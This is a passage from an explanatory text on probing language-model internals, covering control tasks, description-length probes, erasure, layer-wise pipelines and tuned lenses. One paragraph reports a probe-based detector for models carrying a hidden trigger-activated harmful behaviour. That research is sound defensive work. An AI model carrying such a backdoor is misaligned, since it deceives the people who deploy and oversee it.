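H_V(Y) is the same quantity for a reader who sees no data. I_V is ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible function, but only the information a linear probe can extract if V is limited to linear probes. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains as much information about an enemy's plans as the original but gives none of it to a reader who can't break the code. Like decryption, the layers of a network can create usable information.

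Suppose a layer encodes the sense of "bank" in a single number x. In river texts x is always 0, and in money texts it is −1 or 1, equally often. If the senses are equally common, x contains the full 1 bit. But a linear probe's probability for "river" can only rise or only fall as x increases, so it can't favour the middle over both ends. The lowest cross-entropy comes from answering 50% everywhere, which makes the usable information 0. Now suppose the next feedforward part writes |x| into a free dimension of the stream. A linear probe can read the sense from that number with near certainty, and the usable information is 1 bit. The total never changed. (Accuracy can give a different picture. A rule that calls every x above 0.5 "money" and the rest "river" would be right three times in four even before the extra step.)

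Linear probes are a natural choice for transformers because attention heads and the unembedding begin by multiplying a rescaled vector by a matrix. A linear probe therefore roughly tests what a single further component could extract. It doesn't show that any component does extract it, because the probe's weights are fitted to the researcher's labels, while the trained model's matrices are fixed.

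*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) still uses this definition, along with a conditional version that measures what a vector adds beyond another variable the reader already has. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) limits the amount of training data, and its measure is likewise not bound by the data-processing inequality.

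Pimentel and colleagues argue instead for using the most accurate probe available, however complex, because any probe's cross-entropy gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the best probe gives the tightest bound. They trained deep probes on BERT's vectors in eleven languages and compared them with probes on fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every sentence. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits. BERT's vectors left 0.23 bits and fastText's left 0.39, so the gain from context was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. For grammatical relations between words, the gain in English was about 12%, the largest in the study.

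In six of the languages, probes predicted parts of speech slightly better from fastText vectors than from BERT's. This couldn't happen with perfect probes, because BERT's vectors determine the word and the word determines its fastText vector. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the result to limited training data, which meant that even these deep probes were partly measuring how easy the information was to extract. They end by recommending that researchers study ease of extraction.

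### What a probe can memorise

A probe that labels "dog" a noun may have learned only that this particular word gets the label "noun". To find out how much a probe can achieve this way, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every distinct word a random part of speech and used it wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might always be an adverb and "run" always a preposition. A probe can learn such a control task only by recognising words and memorising their labels. If 950 of 1,000 test words also occurred in training, and a guess is right 10% of the time, a perfect memoriser gets 955 right. Hewitt and Liang then define:

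selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The experiment used ELMo, a 2018 language model that predates the switch to transformers, and 45 part-of-speech labels. An MLP probe has a nonlinear hidden layer between the vector and the labels.

| Probe | ELMo layer | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
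| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 1 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear | 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The first two probes do equally well on the real task, but the larger MLP can memorise nearly anything, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe memorised a good deal. A very small hidden layer reliably reduced memorisation, but dropout, which randomly disables parts of a probe during training and was then the usual way to restrain one, did not.

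Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, although knowing a language partly means memorising words. A control task also removes ambiguity, since "love" can no longer be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that the paper's other tests had favoured scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its real accuracy, which would have made it the least selective method in the comparison. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that accuracy on random labels depends only on the probe. It also depends on the vectors, because some identify their word more clearly than others.

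The original design is still in use, as in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), and others have adapted it to control for different shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies probes to states from a model's written reasoning to predict whether patching in a given state will recover the answer. Patching succeeds more often with states from early positions, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The paper measures selectivity with AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure (0.5 for guessing). The real probes beat the control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they must be detecting something besides position.

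### Counting the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort it takes to reach a given accuracy. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the vectors, but only the sender has the labels. The measure is the number of bits she must send to give the receiver the labels. If the vectors make the labels easy to predict, a few examples are enough to train a good probe, and the remaining labels take very few bits to send.

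In the online version, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first t₁ labels, with K possible values each, cost log₂ K bits apiece. Both sides then train the same probe on everything sent so far and use it to encode the next block:

description length = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(each later label | its vector, probe trained on the earlier blocks)

In an invented example, a probe predicts which of two senses "bank" has in each of 1,000 uses. For simplicity, it gives the right sense the same probability throughout a block.

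| Labels sent | Layer A: probability of right sense | Layer A: bits | Layer B: probability of right sense | Layer B: bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 100 | 0.50 | 100.0 | 0.50 | 100.0 |
| 101 to 500 | 0.95 | 29.6 | 0.60 | 294.8 |
| 501 to 1,000 | 0.98 | 14.6 | 0.98 | 14.6 |
| Total | | 144.2 | | 409.4 |

Both probes reach the same final accuracy, so accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the layers. The description lengths differ because the probe for layer B needed far more examples to reach that accuracy.

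A second version, the variational code, includes the probe's description length directly. The total is the number of bits needed to send the probe's weights plus the number needed to send the labels once the receiver has the probe. A weight that needs little precision takes fewer bits. The code length for the weights is KL(β‖α), the divergence of the trained distribution over weights, β, from a distribution α that the sender and receiver agreed on beforehand.

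On ELMo's first layer, Voita and Titov's probe reached 97.5% accuracy on real part-of-speech labels and 91.9% on random ones. The variational code needed 85 kilobits for the real labels and 470 for the random ones, and the online code needed 96 and 515. Measured by code length, the random labels took more than five times as much effort, though accuracy differed by less than six points.

These results also help explain why selectivity and description length rank ELMo's first and second layers differently. In Hewitt and Liang's test, selectivity was higher for the second layer (31.4) than for the first (26.0). Description length was better for the first layer, where the real labels took 85 kilobits, compared with 103 for the second. For the random labels, it rose from 470 kilobits in the first layer to 612 in the second, apparently because it is harder to tell from the second layer which word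 a vector belongs to. This lowers accuracy on the control task and so raises selectivity, even though the real parts of speech are also slightly harder to extract. Description length therefore seems the safer measure for comparing layers. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues recommend considering it alongside control tasks and the simplest probe that will do.

### Untrained networks

A network can make a property easier to read without having learned anything. In Alain and Bengio's digit classifier, the layers cut the probes' error from 8% to 2% while their weights were still random. The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues also covers newly initialised transformers, so an untrained model retains the whole text. A probe shows that training made a property easier to read only if it does better on the trained model than on the same architecture with random weights.

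This gap is often small when measured by ordinary accuracy. Voita and Titov note that researchers had to shrink the probe or its training set to get a clear difference. The problem gets worse as the probe becomes more powerful. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues on tests that map a network's internal states to a proposed algorithm. If the mapping is complex enough, even a randomly initialised network will appear to implement the algorithm.

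### Bloom's taxonomy and the wording of questions

The text itself provides another baseline. Teachers use Bloom's taxonomy to sort exercises into six levels of difficulty: remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (Raimondi and Gabbrielli, 2026) trained linear probes to recognise these levels in 1,128 questions, 188 at each level. The probes read the last token's vector in four open models. Accuracy reached 90% at layer 2 in Qwen3-4B, at layer 4 in Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek model based on Llama, and at layer 11 in Gemma-3-4B.

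A question that starts with "define" or "list" is probably at the lowest level, and one that starts with "design" is probably at the highest. Raimondi and Gabbrielli trained a classifier only on weighted word counts, and it got 73% right. One based on sentence embeddings, which summarise a whole sentence in a single vector, got 62%. Guessing would get 16.7%, so word counts alone achieve about three quarters of the probes' improvement over guessing. The difference in question length between levels narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053).

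The remaining 17 points may reflect more than wording. Raimondi and Gabbrielli argue that the models encode something beyond it, because the probes mostly confuse neighbouring levels, while the text classifiers' errors are more scattered. This is some evidence for their view, but the gap could also arise because a language model represents wording better than word counts can. For example, it places "enumerate" near "list" even if only one of them occurred in the training questions. The sentence embeddings should have the same advantage, however, and they did worse. The probes regularly confuse only one pair of distant levels, apply and create, which again points to wording, since questions at both levels are often phrased as commands. A stricter test would train the probes on questions with some verbs and test them on questions with others.

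The researchers also measured the distance between the average vectors of neighbouring levels, without a probe, and found that it grew with depth. The distance would also grow if the vectors simply got longer as layers added to them, so it would need rescaling before it could count as evidence of better separation.

To test whether the models use this information, Raimondi and Gabbrielli steered one model by adding the difference between the average "create" vector and the average vector of a lower level. The level predicted by the probe rose by about 1 to 1.5, which was nearly guaranteed because the probe had learned to tell the same groups of vectors apart. They acknowledge that the shift doesn't establish any change in the model's reasoning. In the output samples they give, a list of questions about graphs turned towards interpreting the data after steering at layer 5, and the text broke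 down into repeated words after steering at layer 20.

### From decodable to used

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests for use by removing a property and watching what the model does without it. Suppose a linear probe for a two-way property has found the direction w. The component of a vector h along w can be subtracted:

h′ = h − ((h · w) / ‖w‖²) w

With h = (3, 1) and w = (1, 1), the dot product is 4 and ‖w‖² is 2, so we subtract 2w and get (1, −1). The probe's weights now give a score of 0 to this vector and to every other vector altered in the same way. A new linear probe may still find the property along another direction, so the researcher repeats the process until a new one can no longer find it. She then passes the altered vectors to the rest of the model and measures how much its predictions change.

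When the test removed parts of speech and other linguistic properties from BERT's vectors, it showed that probe accuracy was a poor guide to which properties BERT used to predict words. This result also reopened the question of which layers of BERT handle which parts of language, because earlier answers had relied on probes.

Erasure results can be ambiguous whether or not behaviour changes. Behaviour may stay the same because something else in the model compensated, as with other ablations. It may also change because the removal damaged other information that shares the erased directions. Removing an equal number of random directions gives a baseline for general damage, but not for damage to closely related properties. Erasure also removes only what a linear probe can find, and later layers may recover the rest because they are nonlinear.

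Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, tested probes and erasure on a small transformer where they knew which quantities each task required. Every input had three numbers, a, b and c, and a marker for one of two tasks. The first task needed the remainders of a divided by 29 and b divided by 31. The second needed the same remainder of a, and the remainder of c divided by 23. Linear probes found only the two remainders needed for the task at hand, while nonlinear probes also found the one that wasn't needed.

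The researchers then searched for the weights that compute each remainder and disabled them. Without the weights for a, the model failed at both tasks. Without those for b, it failed at the first task but kept some of its ability at the second, and the reverse held for c. Amnesic probing with LEACE, a more recent erasure method, did not reveal this pattern. The model is tiny, but the result makes it hard to treat erasure as conclusive evidence of what a larger model uses.

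Barez and colleagues describe an alternative that combines probes with activation patching. A researcher patches only the part of a vector that lies along the probe's directions. The researcher then doesn't need to erase every trace of the property, but must still choose the right layer and token.

For some purposes, it's enough that a property can be decoded. In 2024 work described in the survey, MacDiarmid and colleagues built a detector for models with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger sets off. The detector used only a direction computed from simple pairs, such as "yes" and "no" answers to whether the model is doing something dangerous. It distinguished triggered inputs from normal ones with an AUROC above 99%. Such a detector can work even if the model doesn't use the direction, as long as the direction still correlates with the harmful behaviour in new situations.

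### Jealousy in the early layers

Shou and Guan (2026), in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, looked in eight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models for jealousy and two conditions psychologists associate with it: somebody else does better, and the activity matters to the person who falls behind. For each of the three, they had an AI model write 200 pairs of short stories that differed in that concept but were otherwise as similar as possible. In one pair, the narrator sings off-key at a talent show, and the next performer is either superb or forgets the words. As a placebo, they used whether a story took place on a Tuesday or a Thursday.

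Shou and Guan used the average difference between the vectors of the two stories in each pair as their probe. A held-out pair counted as correct if the story with the condition lay further along this direction, so guessing would get 50%. They kept both stories of a pair together in either the training or the test set, because the probe could otherwise have benefited from training on a near-copy of a test story.

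Probe accuracy fluctuated widely in the early layers and settled near 100% in the middle-to-late ones. In some conditions it also peaked in the very early layers, but probes trained there did poorly on later layers. Shou and Guan suspect these probes had picked up surface features such as sentence length.

That may well be right, but poor transfer isn't enough to show it. If a later layer holds the same content in rotated coordinates, a sound probe from an early layer will fail there too. Testing the early probes on pairs of equal length would help separate the two explanations.

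The accuracy near 100% also calls for some caution. Each story came with a question, such as whether the other person's advantage was "High" or "Low", and the probe read the vector just before the answer. Shou and Guan kept only the pairs that the model answered correctly, so the vectors for the two stories have to differ near the top of the stack, where the model is about to output different words.

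Steering provides better evidence here than it did for Bloom's taxonomy, because the outcome measured was the model's own answer. Shou and Guan used a second set of stories and had the models rate jealousy from 1 to 5. In the middle-to-late layers, adding the direction for either condition raised the rating and subtracting it lowered the rating, while the weekday direction had little effect. They chose steering over erasure because a model might compensate for what is erased, although erasure also lowered the ratings in Gemma-3-12B. Steering had erratic effects in the early layers, where some of the probes had scored so well.

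## Do later layers hold more meaning than earlier ones?

Before neural networks became standard, language analysis was often done by a series of programs run in a fixed order. One program labelled each word's part of speech. Others used those labels to work out the sentence's grammatical structure, find the names in it, decide who did what to whom (the semantic roles) and link phrases that refer to the same thing (coreference). Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) argued in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* that BERT's layers follow this order too. If they do, and if other models are similar, representations shift roughly from form to meaning in later layers.

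Tenney and colleagues trained probes for eight such tasks. Each probe received only the vectors of the words it had to label. For example, a probe labeling "toronto" as a city or a sports team in "he smoked toronto in the playoffs" didn't receive the vector for "playoffs". BERT's attention had to have already brought information from "playoffs" into the vector for "toronto".

### Centre of gravity and expected layer

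To find a task's centre of gravity, a researcher trains one probe on a weighted mix of all the layers, with the embedding as layer 0:

mix = γ · Σ s(l) h(l)

centre of gravity = Σ l · s(l)

Training sets the scale γ and the weights s(l), which are positive and add up to 1. A high centre of gravity means the probe relies mostly on upper layers.

The expected layer comes from a series of probes. The first reads only layer 0, the next reads a mix of layers 0 and 1, and so on up the stack. If Δ(l) is the improvement in score from adding layer l, then, with both sums starting at layer 1,

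expected layer = Σ l · Δ(l) / Σ Δ(l)

This is roughly the layer at which the probes first get an example right, excluding examples they already get right from the embedding (layer 0). The excluded examples can be the majority. For parts of speech, the probes got 89% right at layer 0.

In the 24-layer version of BERT, Tenney and colleagues found the same progression with both measures, from parts of speech to phrases, grammatical relations, semantic roles and finally coreference. The 12-layer version gave the same general order. However, most of the improvement in score came in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early improvement to easy examples that a probe can guess from shallow statistics. They also found that syntactic tasks relied on a few layers, while semantic tasks used nearly the whole network.

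Individual sentences often departed from this order. On their conference poster, Tenney and colleagues traced the "toronto" sentence through the 12-layer model. By layer 2 or 3, the probes had settled on Toronto as the one getting "smoked", but the entity label changed from place to organisation only over layers 3 to 7. A classical program would have labelled the name first. In "china today blacked out a cnn interview", the probes first labelled "today" as a common noun and a date, then as part of a TV network's name around layers 3 to 5.

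### Depth or spread?

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, checked how closely the published figures follow the classical order. The expected layer correlated strongly with that order (0.933). The centre of gravity correlated only weakly (0.319), and with eight tasks a correlation that size could easily be chance (p = 0.44).

Niu and colleagues object that the expected layer mixes up how deep a task's gains occur with how evenly they are spread. Suppose one task gains 9.6 points from layer 1 and nothing afterwards, so its expected layer is 1. A second task gains 5 points from layer 1 and 0.2 from each of the other 23 layers. Its expected layer is 6.75, although layer 1 helped it 25 times as much as any other layer did. The real data look somewhat like this. The largest gain came within the first four layers for every task, and from the first layer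 for six of the eight. How evenly a task's gains were spread also tracked the classical order almost as well as the expected layer did. They conclude that BERT may just as well process surface form, syntax and meaning in parallel, with meaning spread more evenly over the layers.

The expected layer is still informative, because if a task keeps improving up to layer 20, some of its examples do need the upper layers. But it is better evidence of how far up the layers a task keeps improving than of where BERT performs the task.

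A separate problem is that the mixing weights reflect the length of a layer's vectors as well as their content. Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* with XLNet, a relative of BERT. XLNet's embedding vectors are far shorter than the vectors at its other layers, so a probe has to give them a large weight for them to affect its output. Fayyaz and colleagues instead probed each layer separately and measured description length. They found that linguistic information is concentrated in lower layers in XLNet than in BERT, and in higher layers in ELECTRA, another relative of BERT.

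They suggest that the training task explains the difference. BERT and XLNet learn to recover words of the input, which may require turning a context-rich vector back into something closer to a single word. ELECTRA learns to detect replaced words, which depends on context through the last layer. All three models still did worse towards the last layer than in the middle.

Niu and colleagues also reanalysed ten tasks that Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah had classed as surface, syntactic or semantic in 2019. They used Kendall's τ to compare the order of the tasks' best layers with the supposed order. It is 1 when two orderings agree fully and about 0 when they are unrelated. Across all ten tasks, the agreement was moderate (0.596), but it fell to 0.269 without the two surface tasks, sentence length and word content. With a new probe that learns which layers and words to rely on, run with 20 random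 seeds, the figures were 0.503 and 0.134. The layer the probe relied on most also varied from sentence to sentence and from seed to seed.

This is weaker evidence against a syntax-to-meaning order than it looks, because the "semantic" tasks included tense and subject number. Niu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that these are arguably matters of grammar. If so, there is no reason to expect these tasks to peak in later layers than syntactic ones.

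Layers fall in yet another order when ranked by how much damage erasing a property does. *Amnesic Probing* removed parts of speech from BERT's vectors, which did the most damage at layer 11 of 12 when the input had no masked words and at layer 3 when it had some. In the unmasked case, ordinary probes could read parts of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer. So a property can become readable many layers before the one where the model depends on it most.

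### What survives in later models

A coarse version of the order has held up in work that doesn't average over layer numbers. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (Li, 2022) fitted a bell-shaped distribution to each layer's vectors on ordinary text, then measured how improbable the vectors of odd sentences were. In RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, grammatical errors stood out at lower layers than nonsensical meanings did, and violations of common sense didn't stand out at any layer. The method needs no labels, so it avoids the worry that a probe has learned the task by itself.

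Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, studied a far larger model, DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. They collected about 2,000 pairs of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". They also paired sentences with paraphrases. For each layer, they scored how consistently sentences that lie close together have partners that also lie close together, with 0 meaning no relation.

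Pairs with the same grammar scored above 0.7 at every layer. Paraphrases scored low in the early layers and high in the central ones, with a clear drop only at the last layer. Meaning therefore builds up with depth in this model, but information about syntax remains. The high early score for syntax is unsurprising, because the embeddings alone reveal most of a sentence's sequence of parts of speech. The test was also limited to sentences of at most ten words.

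Acevedo and colleagues averaged the representations of a sentence's translations into six languages to get a rough direction for its meaning. When they removed this direction, a classifier could still identify the part-of-speech pattern 85% of the time, as before. But the share of sentences whose paraphrase was among the three closest candidates fell from 85% to 66%.

Other content becomes harder to read in later layers. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained probes on 25 models to recover a word's base form ("walk" for "walked") and its inflection (past tense). In English, linear probes identified the inflection with roughly 90% to 100% accuracy at all depths. Accuracy on the base form started at 80% to 100% and declined in later layers, and in Turkish it fell from 95% to 25%. The probes did almost as well on random labels attached to each word form, which suggests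 they worked by recognising the word. The decline therefore shows that it becomes harder for a linear probe to identify the word a vector started from.

Not every kind of meaning increases with depth. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) used probes on Llama 3 models to rank stories by whether they share an underlying plot. The scores were low at every layer, between 0.33 and 0.35 out of 1. On a second task, finding phrases with parallel rhetoric in sermons, the score rose from about 0.74 in the first layers to above 0.90 in later ones. This rise may not reflect growing abstraction, because parallel phrases tend to be close together, and a ranking based only on their distance apart scored 0.98.

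The syntax researchers can read from a layer is a poor guide to a model's grammatical ability. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) found that the results of syntax probes on 32 models did not predict how well the models did on tests of English grammar.

### Deleting and swapping layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers or swapped two adjacent ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 24 to 48 layers, and in the 12-layer GPT-2 Small. Without retraining, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token, measured on a million tokens of text. If each layer needed the finished output of the one below, these changes should have ruined the predictions.

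The damage varied widely by layer. Deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic, and the model then spread its probability over many tokens. Belrose and colleagues had earlier found that the first layer was crucial but that deleting any other barely affected predictions. Swapping the last two layers was also catastrophic in the Pythia models, while GPT-2's predictions mostly stayed the same. *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, the conference version of the work by Lad and colleagues, also places most of the damage at the two ends of the stack. In the middle, swapping two adjacent layers did less harm than deleting one.

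From this and other measurements, Lad and colleagues propose four stages:

| Stage | Where | Proposed work | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detokenization | First layers | Join fragments into words and names | Attention goes mostly to nearby tokens; deletion is catastrophic |
| Feature engineering | Up to about the middle | Build up features of the text | Probes improve, but the logit lens prediction barely approaches the final one |
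| Prediction ensembling | From about the middle | Turn features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens become common, peaking about 85% of the way up |
| Residual sharpening | Last few layers | Remove features and tokens that no longer help | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

Lad and colleagues sort neurons, the units inside a feedforward part, by whether their output mainly raises or lowers the scores of a small set of tokens.

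The swaps are evidence against a strict pipeline, in which layer 12 can start only when layer 11 has finished. They don't rule out a looser pipeline in which broad stages matter a great deal, because swapping neighbouring layers moves each by only one position. Many next tokens are easy to guess, so average accuracy may also hide damage to the few that need a long chain of processing. Lad and colleagues call the boundaries between stages fuzzy and expect particular kinds of token to be processed differently.

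But if the last stage removes features, some content should be easier to read before that stage than after it, as the Jacobian lens readings suggested.

### Why the middle often beats the end

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, tested this on 32 practical tasks from a standard benchmark, which involve classifying texts, grouping them by content and ranking them by relevance. For models including Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and Mamba (which isn't a transformer), they used each layer's vectors in turn as the input. In nearly every task, some middle layer beat the last one. The average gain ranged from 2 to 16 percentage points, and the best layer was often about halfway up.

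They offer two explanations: the middle layers compress the text, which discards noise, and the last layer specialises in the training task. To measure compression, they take the vectors of all the tokens in a prompt and compute how much of their total size lies along each of several perpendicular directions. If pᵢ is the share along direction i, then

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The entropy is 0 if all the vectors lie along one line, and higher if they spread out evenly. In Pythia it dips sharply in the middle layers, near the depth where the vectors are most useful. In BERT it stays high throughout.

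This dip may not always reflect a distillation of meaning. Two tokens with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have an entropy of 0.69. Appending 100 to both vectors as a third coordinate lowers the entropy below 0.001, although the tokens differ exactly as much as before. Something like this happens in real models. Li and Subramani found that in GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, a collapse in the number of directions needed to describe the middle layers coincided with a few enormous values. In Qwen2.5-1.5B these reached about 8,000, compared with 30 to 40 in a Llama model that showed no such collapse. Repeating the entropy measurement without the largest dimensions would show how much of Pythia's dip remains. BERT is also hard to explain as distillation, because its middle layers outperform its last one with hardly any compression.

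Specialisation explains more of the evidence. Skean and colleagues compared image models trained in different ways. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers of a model trained to predict the next patch of an image, much as a language model predicts the next token. In four models trained in other ways, accuracy rose until the last layer. They conclude that predicting the next item in a sequence causes the middle-layer peak. That may be too narrow, because BERT shows the peak without being trained this way, and a larger study has since found it in other image models.

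### Different vectors within a layer

That study, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026), covers more than 144,000 probe evaluations, over 54,000 of them on language models. Most layer-wise work copies the residual stream once per layer, but Odonnat and colleagues copied eight vectors from each layer, including the outputs of the attention part, the steps inside the feedforward part, and the normalisation that rescales the stream before each part. They tested nine Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models on 24 text classification tasks in 31 languages.

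The best choice was nearly always the output of the second normalisation, just before the feedforward part, somewhere between 50% and 70% of the way up. This table gives the average accuracy for four of the models:

| Model | Stream, last layer (%) | Stream, 60% depth (%) | Second normalisation, 60% depth (%) | Best of all (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 1B | 56.6 | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.6 |
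| Llama 3 8B | 59.9 | 61.3 | 62.3 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6 | 58.3 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5 | 62.6 | 64.2 | 64.3 |

Across nine models, moving the probe from the last layer to 60% depth changed accuracy by −1.1 to +1.3 points when it kept reading the residual stream. Reading the second normalisation at that depth gained 2.0 to 3.5 points. Even with the best layer chosen for each model, the stream alone achieved only 39% of the largest gain available. Middle layers therefore have an advantage here, but it is much smaller than the 16 points at the top of the earlier range. Odonnat and colleagues chose the 60% rule after seeing results on these tasks, so it may do a little worse on new ones.

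The normalised vector can hardly contain more information than the stream it rescales, so it probably suits the probe better. Odonnat and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the tokens in a text, and without rescaling, a few very long vectors can dominate the average. Some apparent differences in meaning between layers may therefore be differences in scale. The choice of vector also mattered for Li and Subramani, whose probes of the middle layers recovered a word's base form with 60% to 90% accuracy from the stream, but only 20% to 40% from the attention output.

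The image experiments suggest that the last layers lose their advantage partly because they suit whatever the network was last trained to do. Middle layers were most useful on pictures unlike the training data, even in models that don't predict the next patch. When Odonnat and colleagues corrupted the test images more heavily, the most useful layer was an earlier one. After they trained a whole model further on the new task, its accuracy curve straightened and rose towards the last layers.

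Which layer is most useful depends on the task. The last layer is the most complete for choosing the next token, which is usually a language model's task. A layer somewhat past the middle often works better for classifying a text or matching it with a paraphrase, and the input word behind a vector is easiest to recover from the early layers. The general content is still present in the last layers, but it becomes harder to extract as they prepare one particular output.

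## Are early predictions rough drafts of the final one?

The last layers of a language model prepare the next token, so earlier layers may hold earlier versions of the same prediction. On this view, the model has a rough guess after a few layers, and every further layer improves it. Belrose and colleagues call this iterative inference and designed the tuned lens to study it. The predictions they extracted with it tended to converge smoothly on the final one, and each layer predicted the next token better than the layer below.

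That pattern is weak evidence by itself, because most deep networks would produce it. The image classifiers that Alain and Bengio probed also became easier to read at nearly every step, yet an early layer that detects edges isn't making a rough guess at "dog". The rough-draft view has to predict something more specific:

- An early guess usually resembles the final one.
- Guesses at different depths have the same format, so one lens can read them all.
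- Stopping a few layers early costs little accuracy.
- Later layers rarely replace a right answer with a wrong one.

A tuned lens trained for one layer works well on neighbouring layers, but in Pythia 12B it does worse on another layer the more the two layers differ in how their dimensions vary together (the rank correlation between similarity and loss is −0.78). Nearby layers therefore seem to share a format that distant layers share only in part.

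### Common words first

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) examined the early guesses by giving four open models the beginnings of Wikipedia passages, cut off at random points. After every layer, they used the tuned lens to find the top-ranked next token. They also sorted each model's vocabulary by how often the tokens occur in Wikipedia, where the ten most common tokens make up about a quarter of the text.

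In Pythia-6.9B, these ten tokens accounted for more than 75% of the top guesses after the first layer, but only about a third of the final predictions. About 80% of the early guesses from this group differed from the final prediction. First-layer guesses from outside the hundred most common tokens changed nearly every time. Gupta and colleagues call the process "guess-then-refine". Early layers have processed little context, so the best available guess is a common word, and later layers replace it with something that fits the text.

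Early predictions change completely four times out of five, so "rough draft" doesn't describe them well. If the first layer predicts "the" and the last layer predicts "Paris", the final prediction keeps nothing of the first. This result fits a default that context overrides better than a single prediction that gradually improves.

### The frequency objection

It's also possible that the guess comes from the lens and not the model. If a layer's vector contains nothing useful about the next token, a lens trained to match the model's final probabilities does best by always returning the average of those probabilities over many texts. That average ranks common words highest.

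A lens that receives no information would still produce both of the main findings, that common words dominate the early guesses and that most of those guesses change. Suppose there are twenty equally common texts, and the model's final prediction gives 100% probability to "the" in two of them and to a different, rarer word in each of the other eighteen. The lens does best by giving "the" 10% and each of the other words 5% for every text. Its top guess is then always "the", which differs from the model's final prediction in 90% of the texts.

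Gupta and colleagues anticipated this objection and made three replies. One is that they trained the lens for every layer in the same way, but common words dominate only in the early layers. This doesn't help much, because the objection also implies that the lens should fall back on word frequency only where the vector contains little useful information.

They also compared the average probability that the lens gives each token with the average at the final layer, and the two matched closely. But the uninformed lens in the example also passes this check. It gives "the" 10% on average, exactly as the model does, even though its top prediction is "the" every time. Belrose and colleagues' definition of an unbiased lens has the same limitation, since it also compares only averages. They wanted an unbiased lens because a rational person's beliefs shouldn't drift in a predictable direction. A series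 of readings must therefore be unbiased to represent a belief responding to evidence, but being unbiased isn't enough to show that it does.

The third reply is the strongest. Gupta and colleagues retrained the lens while reducing the influence of "the" on its training by a factor of 1,000, to about that of a much rarer word. In Pythia-6.9B, "the" remained the second most common top guess in the early layers. If the lens had merely absorbed word frequencies from its training, it should have stopped choosing "the". This evidence is weaker if they reduced the influence by masking most of the positions where the next word was "the". The lens would still have learned something about "the" from the remaining positions, because models give that word some probability at many of them.

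The logit lens gives very different results, with rare tokens dominating the early guesses. Gupta and colleagues reasonably attribute this to its known failure in early layers. But the finding then depends on a single trained lens, whose early-layer advantage in Claude Sonnet 4.5 came almost entirely from its constant b(l). Comparing the full trained lens with b(l) alone at each layer would show how many of the early guesses depend on the text at all.

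Some early predictions are already correct. *Darkness Visible* (2026) measured how often the tuned lens's top token was the actual next word, for about 200,000 tokens in a 12-layer model. The lens was right 3.5% of the time on the embedding, which is no better than always guessing "the" would be in Gupta and colleagues' corpus. It was right 9% of the time after the first layer, 16% after the sixth and 39% after the last. When the current word was "Abraham", the top token was already "Lincoln" after one layer. Early vectors support real predictions where the current word is a strong clue, and elsewhere the lens probably predicts common words.

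The same problem can distort comparisons between lenses. A blog post, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, tested the Jacobian lens by how highly it ranked the model's eventual next token. In GPT-2 Small, it ranked that token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested. Keeping only the largest 1% of the numbers in the lens's matrix made it rank the token higher than the logit lens did at 7 of them. But its top-ranked token across 60 prompts was always one of the same nine, all filler such as commas and spaces. A lens can therefore score well on this test while extracting almost nothing from the text.

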